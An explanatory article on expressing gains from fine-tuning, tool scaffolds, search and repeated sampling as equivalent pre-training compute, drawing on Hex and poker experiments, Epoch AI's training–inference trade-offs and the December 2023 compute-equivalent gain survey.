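# Converting post-training and scaffolding gains into equivalent pre-training compute

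## What is converted, and into what

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text. Developers make one with a single very large training run, called pre-training, and then improve it by cheaper methods: further training on chosen examples, programs that give it tools, or asking it the same question many times and keeping the best answer. These are called post-training enhancements. Since about 2021, researchers have tried to express their value as the amount of extra pre-training computation that would have produced the same improvement.

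Researchers convert these gains into pre-training compute because test scores have no common unit. Suppose an agent program raises a model's score on a coding test from 40% to 50%, and fine-tuning raises the same model's score on a mathematics test by the same ten points. The scores don't show which improvement is bigger. A slightly larger training run might have produced the coding gain, while the mathematics gain might have required a run a hundred times larger. Pre-training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the initial training run, puts both gains on one scale.

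### From pre-training to search

In pre-training, a model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside the network, to improve those predictions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), regards most other methods as ways of using what pre-training produces.

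Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, reproduced the usual training stages at small scale, using chess instead of language. They pre-trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the next move in human games. They then fine-tuned the models, which means training them further on a smaller, more selective dataset, in this case written-out lines of play followed by the solution to a puzzle. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the models attempted puzzles and received a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise. Training made the rewarded play more likely.

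Other enhancements don't change the parameters. A scaffold is a program around the model that gives it tools and memory and organises its calls. AutoGPT, an early scaffold, prompted GPT-4 to list sub-tasks, rank them, store them and carry them out in a loop. A scaffold can also force answers into a required format or hand part of the task to ordinary code, as some of those in *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) do. Repeated sampling means generating several answers and choosing one, for example the most common. A verifier, which is a test, program or model that judges answers, can make the choice instead. Search applies such judgements to unfinished answers. In the Game of 24, where the player must combine four numbers to make 24, Tree of Thoughts has the model propose several next steps, rate them and extend the promising ones.

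The standard measure of pre-training is the loss, the model's average error in predicting text, and it does not reflect any of this. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the loss does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage. In his comparison, tabulated in *Anthropic の研究* (2026) on the Japanese news page oaoage, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of general capability. Pre-training, as measured by the loss, therefore does not explain the difference in their scores.

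### Counting the operations

Two rules of thumb cover most of the arithmetic, and both go back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Running a model of N parameters takes about 2N operations per token, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about three times as much per token. After the forward pass that produces a prediction, a backward pass works out how each parameter should change, and the backward pass costs roughly twice as much as the forward one. Training on D tokens therefore takes

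C ≈ 6ND.

Training Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Generating a 1,000-token answer with the trained model takes 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so the training run used as much compute as about four billion such answers.

The rules need some care with newer systems. Mixture-of-experts models use only part of the network for each token, so N has to mean the active parameters, as *Inference economics of language models* (2025) explains. The 2N rule also omits part of the compute used by attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones, as *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) notes. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore this part because their contexts were only 1,024 tokens long. But by their own formula, in a network 8,192 units wide, the omitted term equals 2N at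 a context of about 98,000 tokens, which an agent can fill on a long task.

### The baseline curve

Converting a score into compute requires a baseline curve, which relates pre-training compute to performance for models without the enhancement. The curve is very regular when performance is measured by loss. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.05, so each tenfold increase in compute (one order of magnitude, or OOM) cuts the loss by about 11%.

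That holds for developers who use the budget well. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. Compute-optimal training usually means following their recipe of about 20 tokens per parameter. Comparing against a model with a poor balance of parameters and data understates the benefit of scaling and overstates the benefit of any enhancement. Many current models depart from the recipe on purpose. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers train small models far past 20 tokens per parameter because small models are cheap to run.

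Task scores are less tidy than loss. The most encouraging evidence comes from Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, who ran 130 training experiments at Apple, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and tested them on twelve benchmarks. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, accuracy Q followed

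−log Q = A / C^α,

where A and α are constants fitted to each benchmark, and Q includes a correction for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests. The formula can trace an S: accuracy rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Curves fitted to the smaller runs predicted the accuracy of runs with up to 6.7 times more compute to within about two percentage points on average. This predictability is what qualifies compute as a common unit.

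This predictability is conditional. When Krajewski and colleagues trained only on general web text, their models stayed at chance on code and mathematics at every budget they tried. Extrapolation also became reliable only above a compute threshold that varied by task. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), however, cites a finding that only a minority of such task curves extrapolate reliably. A baseline curve therefore applies only to a particular task, data mixture and training method.

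### The compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, defined the conversion in the form that most later work uses. A model trained compute-optimally with compute C scores p, and the same model with the enhancement scores p\*. C′ is the compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p\*, also with compute-optimal training. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is C′/C.

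In a toy example, a model with 10 billion parameters is trained on 200 billion tokens, using 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, and scores 40%. With an enhancement it scores 50%. On the baseline curve, an unenhanced model reaches 50% at 6 × 10²² FLOP, so the CEG is 5. At 20 tokens per parameter, the larger model would have about 22 billion parameters and be trained on about 450 billion tokens, since a fivefold budget allows each to grow by the square root of five. Usually nobody has trained a model of exactly that size, so researchers must bound or estimate C′ from published results.

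The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) depends heavily on how steep the baseline curve is. If the curve rises linearly with the logarithm of compute around the scores in question, by s points per order of magnitude, then a gain of g points has a CEG of 10^(g/s).

| Rise of the baseline curve per OOM of compute | CEG of a ten-point gain |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 3.2 |
| 14.3 points (the toy case) | 5 |
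| 10 points | 10 |
| 5 points | 100 |
| 2 points | 100,000 |

If the coding test improves by 20 points per OOM and the mathematics test by 5, the agent program in the opening example has a CEG of about 3 and the fine-tuning a CEG of 100, for the same ten-point gain. Davidson and colleagues warn that a high CEG may mean only that extra pre-training does little for the test in question, so the larger figure does not show that the fine-tuning was the better piece of work. A flat curve also makes the CEG more sensitive to errors in the estimated slope. If the slope on the mathematics test is really 4 or 6 points per OOM instead of 5, the CEG becomes roughly 320 or 46. Where no bare model can do the task at all, as with many jobs that require running code or browsing the web, C′ does not exist and the CEG is undefined.

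The compute equivalent also depends on the choice of score. In the chess experiments, reinforcement learning steadily raised the share of puzzles that a model solved on the first attempt. It hardly changed the share that larger models solved at least once in sixteen attempts, and more pre-training often raised that share more. The same reinforcement learning would convert into a good deal of pre-training compute when scored on first attempts, but almost none when scored on sixteen.

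A CEG at one model size also need not hold at another. Davidson and colleagues point out that one could equally define the gain as the compute an enhancement saves at an unchanged score. In the toy case, suppose the enhancement works poorly in small models, so that an enhanced model needs 6 × 10²¹ FLOP to score 40%. The gain is then 2 by this second definition, compared with 5 by the first. The two definitions agree only if the enhancement gives the same gain at every scale.

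Extra pre-training tends to help across many tasks, whereas learning to use a calculator helps with arithmetic. So even a well-measured CEG of 5 on one test does not mean the model generally matches one with five times the pre-training compute.

### What the gain costs

The CEG measures only the benefit. It excludes the resources used once for any additional training, as well as inference compute, which is the computation the system does each time someone uses it.

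*Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) shows how much a method's compute can differ between training and use. The method trains a small model to propose concepts, which go into the answering model's prompt. During training, scoring the proposals for one problem takes 1,024 generated answers and 1,024 calls to a judge. In use, the method adds one call to the small model, which takes negligible compute on top of the repeated answers the system would have generated anyway.

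The one-time compute used for post-training used to be small compared with pre-training, but that can no longer be assumed. *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts pre-training at 90–99% of all training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act, and adds that later stages can now use significant amounts. In the chess experiments with a 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total compute budget grew.

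When an enhancement needs extra compute at each use, the total depends on how often the model is used. Suppose the enhancement in the toy case consists of generating 100 answers of 1,000 tokens and picking one. Each question then takes 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, against 4.5 × 10¹³ for a single answer from the larger, unenhanced model. The enhancement saves 4.8 × 10²² FLOP of training, but the extra compute per question cancels that saving after about 25 million questions. The enhancement therefore takes far less total compute for someone who wants to demonstrate a capability once, but it may take more for a popular product.

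An operator can often turn this second cost up or down, so p\* needs to be stated for a given budget. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports tests of one trained model in three coding scaffolds. Raising the reasoning-effort setting lengthened the output in all three, and scores rose overall, with some plateaus and dips. The UK AI Security Institute argues in *More compute, more capability* that a single benchmark score doesn't show how large the agent's budget was.

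### Effective compute

Effective compute, a related measure used by forecasters, is easy to confuse with the CEG. It is physical training compute multiplied by a factor for better algorithms, which puts models of different dates on one scale. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) explained it by comparing the compute used to train the models of 2018 with the compute it would have taken to scale up those of 2012 to the same capability. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better pre-training methods halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP carried out two years later counts as 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of effective compute.

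Effective compute is an amount that describes a whole model, while the CEG is a ratio that describes one enhancement on one task. Multiplying a model's training compute by a CEG gives its effective compute only if the task represents capability in general and the ratio holds at that model's scale. With several enhancements, the result also depends on composability, the extent to which their gains multiply.

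Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined how gains depend on scale and how they combine for pre-training methods, where experiments are easier to control. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM network. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a lenient loss target and 29 times less to reach a stricter one. When they combined several improvements, the total gain was 7.9-fold, compared with 21.7-fold if the separate gains had multiplied. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation that relies on effective compute, acknowledges that a single multiplier cannot capture such dependence on scale. Gundlach and colleagues add that when gains grow with scale, the same series of models can show exponential progress against one reference algorithm and none against another.

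## Trading search for training, 2021 to mid-2023

Researchers first measured search in units of training compute in games. A program can play the same game with or without search, the rules determine the winner, and running thousands of matches takes very little compute.

### Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero agents to play Hex, a game in which two players place tokens on a rhombic board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. AlphaZero is a DeepMind method that needs no human games to learn from. Each agent has a neural network that takes a position and outputs promising moves and an estimate of who is ahead. A tree search then explores the promising lines, running the network once at each node, and usually finds a better move than the network alone would. Training adjusts the network towards the moves the search chose, which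 makes the next round of search stronger.

The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, and the networks from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the agents during training, played them against each other, and gave each an Elo rating. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Jones set zero Elo at perfect play, which the existing program MoHex could supply on boards up to 9×9. All of this took about 600 hours on consumer graphics cards.

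As training compute increased, the best rating stayed at the level of random play at first, then rose by about 500 Elo per OOM until it flattened out at perfect play. The same slope fitted all seven board sizes, although perfect play took seven times as much compute with each step up in size. In the rising part of the curve, an agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two games in three. This part serves as a baseline curve with s = 500 Elo, so a search that adds 500 Elo has a CEG of 10. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar training curves that Neumann and Gros found in Connect Four and Pentago, so the pattern isn't unique to Hex.

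Jared Kaplan suggested the extra experiment that produced the exchange rate. Jones took agents trained on the 9×9 board and varied their search from 1 node per move to 512. Every agent had trained with 64 nodes, according to *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which reanalyzed the data. Differences between one agent's ratings therefore came only from the search during play. At a fixed rating, a tenfold increase in training compute reduced the compute needed during play by a factor of about fifteen, down to the minimum of one node per move.

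Conversely, k times more search is worth about k^0.85 times more training. If that rate held over the whole range, going from 1 node to 64 would have a CEG of about 34. The rate can't hold indefinitely, because each agent's rating levelled off as its search grew. The training compute in this comparison also includes a 64-node search for every move of self-play, whereas language-model pre-training involves no search.

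The result surprised Jones, who had expected improving play through search to take much less compute than improving it through training. Jones reasoned that a search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve the network's play across all positions.

### Poker

Noam Brown, who built poker programs at Carnegie Mellon University before moving to Meta and then OpenAI, gave a much larger figure in an interview on the podcast No Priors. He described a match that his group's program lost to professional players. The program had trained for about two months on a thousand processors, but it acted instantly, while the professionals stopped to think about hard decisions. After the loss, Brown calculated that adding search would have been equivalent to scaling up the model and its training 100,000 times, compared with the roughly 100 times he had managed over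 three years of doctoral work.

Brown (2026) says in *RL for LLMs* that the comparison comes from a "medium-sized poker game" in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017), a paper he wrote with Tuomas Sandholm, so he measured something narrower than poker as a whole. Full no-limit poker was too large to solve, so programs sorted similar hands into buckets, treated all the hands in a bucket alike, and solved this simplified game in advance to produce a solution called a blueprint. More buckets make the blueprint finer but take more computation, and Brown likens their number to the number of parameters in a neural network. Search here means solving the rest of a hand in finer detail once the hand is under way.

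Brown and Sandholm tested this in three reduced versions of Texas hold'em. They measured exploitability, which is how much a strategy loses, relative to perfect play, against an opponent who exploits all its weaknesses. It is given in thousandths of a big blind (a forced bet) per hand. The last column below, calculated from their results, shows the increase in buckets that would match the effect of their best search method on the smallest blueprint.

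| Game | 200 buckets | 2,000 buckets | Largest blueprint | 200 buckets with search | Equivalent increase in buckets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small flop hold'em | 88.7 | 37.4 | 9.1 (30,000) | 9.6 | about 140× |
| Large flop hold'em | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 (30,000) | 49.1 | about 110× |
| Turn hold'em | 684.6 | 465.1 | 345.5 (20,000) | 113.3 | about 180,000×, extrapolated |

Only turn hold'em gives a figure near 100,000, and that figure is probably too high because it is extrapolated. In that game, a hundredfold increase in buckets halved exploitability, while search cut it by a factor of six, to a lower level than any blueprint reached. Matching the search therefore means extending the trend more than three orders of magnitude beyond the largest blueprint. The trend is unlikely to last that long. The game has about 55 million distinct situations for each sequence of bets, which is only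 276,000 times 200. A blueprint with that many buckets would not simplify the game at all, and its exploitability should be close to zero, so the curve has to steepen somewhere before that point. In the two flop games, where the data cover the whole comparison, the equivalent is a little over 100.

Buckets are also only a proxy for compute, and the comparison leaves out the compute used by the search itself. Libratus, the program with which Brown and Sandholm beat four leading professionals in 2017, took 3 million core-hours to train and ran on 1,200 processor cores, according to Brown's *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games*. Search did not always help. The simplest method, which assumes that both players have followed the blueprint so far, did well in most tests but raised exploitability from 41 to 397 in large flop hold'em with 30,000 buckets.

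### Lines of constant performance

In July 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI brought several such exchanges into one framework in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*. They start by plotting possible systems on a chart with training compute on one axis and inference compute on the other, both in orders of magnitude (OOMs). A line joins all the systems with the same score, and its slope is the exchange rate, the number of OOMs of inference compute that replace one OOM of training compute.

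The line also has a limited useful length, called the span. Towards either end, a system needs more and more of one kind of compute to save a little of the other. The shaded spans on the charts end where the exchange rate becomes worse than six to one. A technique with a good exchange rate but a short span can replace only a small amount of training.

The simplest case needs no search, only a choice of model size. Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted the loss of their Chinchilla models as

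L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where E is the loss that no amount of scaling removes, and the other two terms are the losses from having too small a model (N parameters) and too little data (D tokens). Since I = 2N for inference and T = 6ND for training, N = I/2 and D = T/(3I), which gives

L = E + A(I/2)^−α + B(T/(3I))^−β.

Holding L fixed and solving for T at each value of I traces a line of constant performance. With Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the compute-optimal model owes 45% of its removable loss to its size and 55% to its data. Halving the model raises the size term by a factor of 2^0.34, from 45 to 57. The data term then has to fall from 55 to 43, which takes 2.4 times as much data. Since the model is half as large, training compute rises by only 20%. Further cuts soon become expensive:

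| Model smaller by | Data needed | Training compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 2.4× | 1.2× |
| 4× | 12× | 2.9× |
| 6.5× | 110× | 17× |
| 8× | 800× | 100× |

A model more than about ten times smaller can't reach the same loss, however much data it is trained on. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that the useful range extends to about 0.7 OOM of inference saved for 1.2 OOM more training. The rounded exponents used here, with the six-to-one cut-off, give a saving nearer 0.8 OOM. The constants A, B and E drop out of the calculation, so the range is the same at every scale.

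For developers who follow the compute-optimal recipe, changing a model's size can reduce inference compute but not training compute, because they already use as little training compute as they can for a given loss. Pruning, which removes a network's least important connections and retrains it, has the same limitation. In the image models that Villalobos and Atkinson examined, it cut inference compute by up to about 1 OOM but required extra training. To replace training with inference, a developer needs search or repeated attempts.

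### Tree search near perfect play

Villalobos and Atkinson replicated and extended Jones's Hex experiments. They modelled an agent's rating as the sum of two S-curves, one in training compute and one in the number of search nodes. Among weak agents, a little more than 1.6 OOM of extra inference replaced 1 OOM of training, a worse rate than Jones's fifteenfold (about 1.2 OOM). The rates may differ because Jones compared the lowest-compute combinations of training and search across networks of many sizes, while Villalobos and Atkinson used agents whose size followed a single scaling rule, to isolate the effect of search.

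Among strong agents the exchange rate almost reversed, and 1.1 OOM of inference replaced 1.6 OOM of training. Making networks larger stopped helping about 500 Elo short of perfect play, and only more search closed the gap. At perfect play, training and search could no longer be traded, because a single combination minimised both. A CEG measured for search in weak agents would therefore have been too low for strong ones and would not have applied at perfect play.

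### Repeated sampling

Repeated sampling gave language models a cruder form of search. Its value depends on how easy it is to recognise a good answer. Suppose a model solves a programming problem once in 100,000 attempts. A thousand attempts will include a correct program about 1% of the time, and a million almost always will. The million attempts amount to a solution if a set of tests can pick out the correct program, but they are nearly useless if a person has to check each one.

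Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k samples is correct, which suits tasks where answers are easy to check. A second score, n@k, allows only n submissions chosen from the k samples, as in a programming contest, so it also measures how well the system chooses.

The main evidence came from AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for competitive programming that Li and colleagues described in 2022. A version with 300 million parameters and a million samples per problem beat a version with 9 billion parameters and a thousand samples per problem. The larger model took about 100 times as much compute to train, because it had 30 times as many parameters and was trained on more data.

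That gives the extra samples a CEG of at least 100, but the increase in inference compute depends on the comparison. Inference compute rose a thousandfold relative to the same small model with a thousand samples. It rose only about 33-fold relative to the large model, because each sample from the small model took one-thirtieth as much compute. A line of constant performance uses the second comparison, so the AlphaCode result trades about 1.5 OOM of inference compute for 2 OOM of training compute. The large model was sampling too, so this figure measures the effect of going from a thousand samples to a million, not the overall value of sampling.

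Comparing two results can easily give a more favourable trade-off than fitting a whole curve. Villalobos and Atkinson fitted AlphaCode's scores with ten submissions per problem and found that at most 1.45 orders of magnitude (OOM) of inference compute could be exchanged for 1 OOM of training compute. AlphaCode's filter sometimes discarded correct programs, so beyond some point more samples stopped helping.

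With unlimited submissions, their fit implied that 3 to 4 OOM more inference could replace up to 2 OOM of training at small scales, and that 6 OOM could replace 4 OOM near perfect accuracy. They had little confidence in the larger figures, which required extrapolating the curve over twice the range of the data. The fit also assumed that accuracy always approaches 100% as samples accumulate. But the pass@k score of Minerva, a Google model for mathematics, levelled off, and AlphaCode's might have done the same with enough samples.

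### The rules of thumb

From these cases Villalobos and Atkinson drew rough rules for models such as GPT-4:

| Kind of task | Extra inference | Training replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 1–2 OOM | about 1 OOM |
| Tasks with sequential reasoning or separable parts | 2–3 OOM | about 2 OOM |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many cheap attempts | 5–6 OOM | 3–4 OOM |

In CEG terms, these are gains of about 10, 100, and 1,000 to 10,000. The researchers excluded from the first rule any question that depends on a specific fact, since a model that never learned a date can't find it by searching. They had seen the largest exchange only in programming and formal mathematics, where a computer can check the program or proof.

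The second rule has the least support. It covers methods such as chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps. Villalobos and Atkinson did not fit a curve for these methods because they had found little data on how they scale, and because a developer usually either uses such a method or doesn't. Their best example was Tree of Thoughts, whose accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of nodes searched. The higher figure also allows for combining techniques. In Hex, changing model size and search together gave a span close to the sum of the two separate spans, but Villalobos and Atkinson expected most combinations to do worse.

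For a single answer, even the largest of these exchanges uses little compute compared with training. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train and takes about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token to run, so generating a 1,000-token answer a million times would use a thousandth of the training compute. Inference compute adds up for a service with many users, and later studies budgeted for training and lifetime use together. Villalobos and Atkinson concluded that companies would sell models at low inference settings while a few users could run much stronger versions. They suggested that safety researchers use heavy inference to preview capabilities before they became widely available.

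All these calculations assume that the network is already good enough to benefit from search. Brown argued in a 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, that extra thinking would have barely helped GPT-2, just as a pigeon would not play better chess by thinking for a thousand years. The calculations also assume a fixed training method, so that only the amounts of compute vary along a line.

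For language models, that second assumption failed soon afterwards. AlphaCode and Minerva date from 2022, before OpenAI's o1 and its successors learned through reinforcement learning to use long chains of reasoning. Choosing the most common of many answers raised Minerva's score on a mathematics benchmark from 33.6% to 50.3%, but Brown notes that this method stops helping before 100 samples. In his account, o1 worked for seconds, o3 for minutes and a later mathematics model for hours, and by 2026 scaffolds were running for days or weeks. The 2023 exchange rates for language models therefore describe older systems that could make much less use of additional inference.

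## The compute-equivalent gain survey of December 2023

The exchange rates of 2021 to mid-2023 covered search, repeated sampling and the choice of model size. Developers were also improving language models in ways those studies had not measured, such as fine-tuning them on selected data or giving them a web browser. In December 2023 Pablo Villalobos, one of the two researchers behind Epoch AI's exchange rates, published a broader survey with Tom Davidson of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Jean-Stanislas Denain of UC Berkeley and Guillem Bas of the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Epoch AI later called their measure, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), "a standard way" to value algorithmic innovations. Eli and Joel took the survey as their starting point in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*.

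Davidson and colleagues used results from papers that had introduced an enhancement, and ran no experiments of their own. They looked for scores with and without the enhancement at several model sizes, then converted the difference into equivalent training compute. For each benchmark, they listed the pairs in which a smaller enhanced model beat a larger plain one, and kept the pair with the largest ratio of training compute unless they had a reason to reject it. If there was no such pair, they made a rough estimate from one in which the enhanced model almost matched the plain one, or fitted a curve to the plain models' scores. They assumed that a developer would use the extra compute to train on more of the usual pre-training text, not on data chosen for the task.

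### Three ways to calculate a gain

The simplest calculation compares a small enhanced model with a large plain one that it beats. Toolformer is a version of GPT-J, an open model with about 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned to call a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translator and a calendar. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train and GPT-J about 1.5 × 10²², so Davidson and colleagues put the CEG at more than 20. This is a lower bound because GPT-3's compute was not enough to match Toolformer, and the results don't show how much would have been.

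The bound also depends on the task. On question answering, Toolformer beat OPT, a 66-billion-parameter model trained with seven times as much compute as GPT-J, so the CEG is above 7. On translation, Toolformer gained almost nothing even though it could call a translator, so the CEG is about 1.

A second calculation applies when the literature gives a gain in points and two scores for the baseline. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained verifiers at OpenAI to choose among a model's solutions to competition mathematics problems. Outcome supervision teaches a verifier only whether a whole solution is right, usually based on its final answer. Process supervision teaches it whether each step is right, so a solution that reaches the correct answer through faulty reasoning no longer counts as a good example. In a set of small models, process supervision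 raised the share of problems solved by about 8 percentage points.

To convert those 8 points, Davidson and colleagues needed a slope. With outcome supervision the small models solved 52% of the problems, and models with about 200 times more pre-training compute solved 72%. If the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, 20 points take a factor of 200, and 8 points take

200^(8/20) ≈ 8.

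A 6-point gain would have given a compute-equivalent gain of 5, and a 10-point gain would have given 14. Two scores aren't enough to tell whether the line is straight, and these two come from verifiers that were trained differently. The small outcome-based verifier was trained on labels from the large process-based verifier, while the large outcome-based verifier was trained on automatic checks of final answers. The small process-based verifier also got its step labels from the large one, so the 8-point gain relied on a model with 200 times more compute.

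The estimate of the training compute needed for this gain comes from the large models instead, for which human labellers marked 800,000 steps. At about 50 tokens per step and two passes through the data, the training took roughly 0.001% of the compute that Davidson and colleagues assumed for GPT-4. The compute was trivial, but the labelling would have taken about 1,100 hours even at five seconds per label. The large models also gained less, about 6 points, which converts to a CEG of about 5 using the same slope.

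The third calculation fits a line to several plain models and finds where the enhanced model would fall on it. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) made Minerva by continuing to train Google's PaLM models on 38.5 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and scientific papers, along with some general text. They took care to keep the notation in these pages, much of which standard cleaning removes. They tested the models on MATH, a set of school competition problems. For the last row below, they sampled many answers to each problem and submitted the most common one.

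| Score on MATH | 8 billion parameters | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 1.5% | 4.4% | 8.8% |
| Minerva | 14.1% | 27.6% | 33.6% |
| Minerva with majority voting | 25.4% | 43.4% | 50.3% |

The smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM, which took 67 times as much compute to train as the smallest PaLM, so the CEG of the fine-tuning is more than 67. The fitted line rises by only about 4 points for each tenfold increase in compute. On that line, PaLM 8B would need 1,700 times its compute to reach the smallest Minerva's 14.1%. To reach the 25.4% that Minerva gets with majority voting, it would need 1.2 million times its compute, or about 4.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is more than 2,000 times the survey's estimate for GPT-4.

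Davidson and colleagues found such figures implausibly high and attributed them to the straight-line extrapolation. PaLM's scores support this explanation. The score rose by 2.9 points from the small model to the middle one and by 4.4 points from the middle one to the largest, although compute grew by nearly the same factor each time, so the curve was steepening. The PaLM models span less than 2 OOM of compute, and the voting estimate lies 4 OOM beyond the largest model.

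The summary table is only partly more cautious. It lists a gain of more than 67 times for the fine-tuning and more than 2,000 times for fine-tuning with voting. Comparing PaLM models could not establish a bound of 2,000, because their compute differs by a factor of at most 67. The 2,000 figure evidently comes from another fitted line, for a set of university science problems called OCWCourses, where the estimate was 2,400.

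### The estimates and their costs

The table below gives the main results, excluding agents such as LATS. Where the gain varied by benchmark, the CEG column mostly gives the highest value. One-time compute is a share of pre-training compute, and inference compute is a multiple of what the model used before.

| Type | Enhancement | CEG | One-time compute | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
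| Tools | Toolformer | >20 | 0.1% | 1× |
| Tools | WebGPT (web browser) | >13 | 0.01% | 1× |
| Tools | Looking up similar text in a database | >43 | <3.3% | <1.1× |
| Prompting | Solved examples in the prompt | >26 | none | 5–50× |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | >9 | none | 10× |
| Verification | Verifier choosing among 100 answers | >26 | 0.05% | 200× |
| Verification | Process instead of outcome supervision | about 8 | 0.001% | 1× |
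| Selection | AlphaCode's six techniques | about 6 | 0.45% | <2× |
| Data | Minerva, mathematics tests | >67 | 10% | 1× |
| Data | Minerva with voting, mathematics tests | >2,000 | 10% | >64× |
| Data | Orca (learning from a larger model) | about 10 | 2.5% | 1× |
| Data | Coding puzzles written by the model | >22 | 0.04% | 1× |
| Instruction tuning | InstructGPT, human preference | >3,900 | 0.31% | 1× |
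| Instruction tuning | InstructGPT, three language benchmarks | >130 | 0.31% | 1× |

Most of the compute-equivalent gains are above 5, and many are above 20. Fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the original training compute. In a summary on Epoch AI's site, Davidson and colleagues gave the typical range as 5 to 30 on relevant benchmarks. If that is right, a developer with a small budget could get the effect of a training run costing many times more, at least on some tasks.

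The meaning of each figure depends on what the original researchers compared. WebGPT is a version of GPT-3 that learned to use a browser from about 6,200 demonstrations by people answering questions. Its CEG of 13 comes from increasing the number of demonstrations eightfold, which helped more than going from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters. The figure therefore measures the gain from more demonstrations, and the gain from having a browser at all could be larger or smaller. The inference multiple of 1 also looks too low, because the model has to issue commands and read pages before it answers.

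The verifier result comes from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. Researchers at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on 7,500 of them, sampled 100 solutions to each, and trained a copy of the model to predict which solutions were correct. On new problems, a 6-billion-parameter model that generated 100 answers and submitted the one the verifier scored highest beat a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Both models were fine-tuned, so the comparison isolates the verifier's effect fairly well. However, the smaller system needed 100 generations and 100 checks per problem, and by that count it used about seven times as much compute per problem as the large model.

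Most of the gain from AlphaCode's six techniques came from changes to fine-tuning, although the survey labels them "sample selection". With 1,000 candidate programs and ten submissions per problem, the 1-billion-parameter model solved 6.7% of problems without the techniques. Five changes to fine-tuning raised this to 12.4%. Adding the sixth technique, which groups programs by how they behave on generated tests and submits one from each large group, brought the score to 12.2%. The CEG comes from comparing the plain 1-billion-parameter model with a 300-million-parameter model that used all six techniques. The smaller model solved 7.5% of problems, slightly more than the larger one, with about one-sixth of the compute.

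Orca is a 13-billion-parameter model that Microsoft researchers fine-tuned on millions of explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests. OpenAI had not published ChatGPT's training compute, so Davidson and colleagues assumed it was 4 to 24 times Orca's and took the geometric mean, about 10. The one-time compute figure leaves out the training of the teachers. The method needs a stronger teacher, so it can't improve the best existing model.

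InstructGPT has the largest number in the table. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on examples of people following instructions, trained a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and then used reinforcement learning to make GPT-3's answers score higher on the reward model. According to the survey, the instruction examples improved human ratings more than a 30-fold increase in model size would have, and the reinforcement learning added more than a further 130-fold increase would have. Multiplying the two gives 3,900, but a footnote to the same passage has 4 × 130 = 520. Multiplying also assumes that the gains compound.

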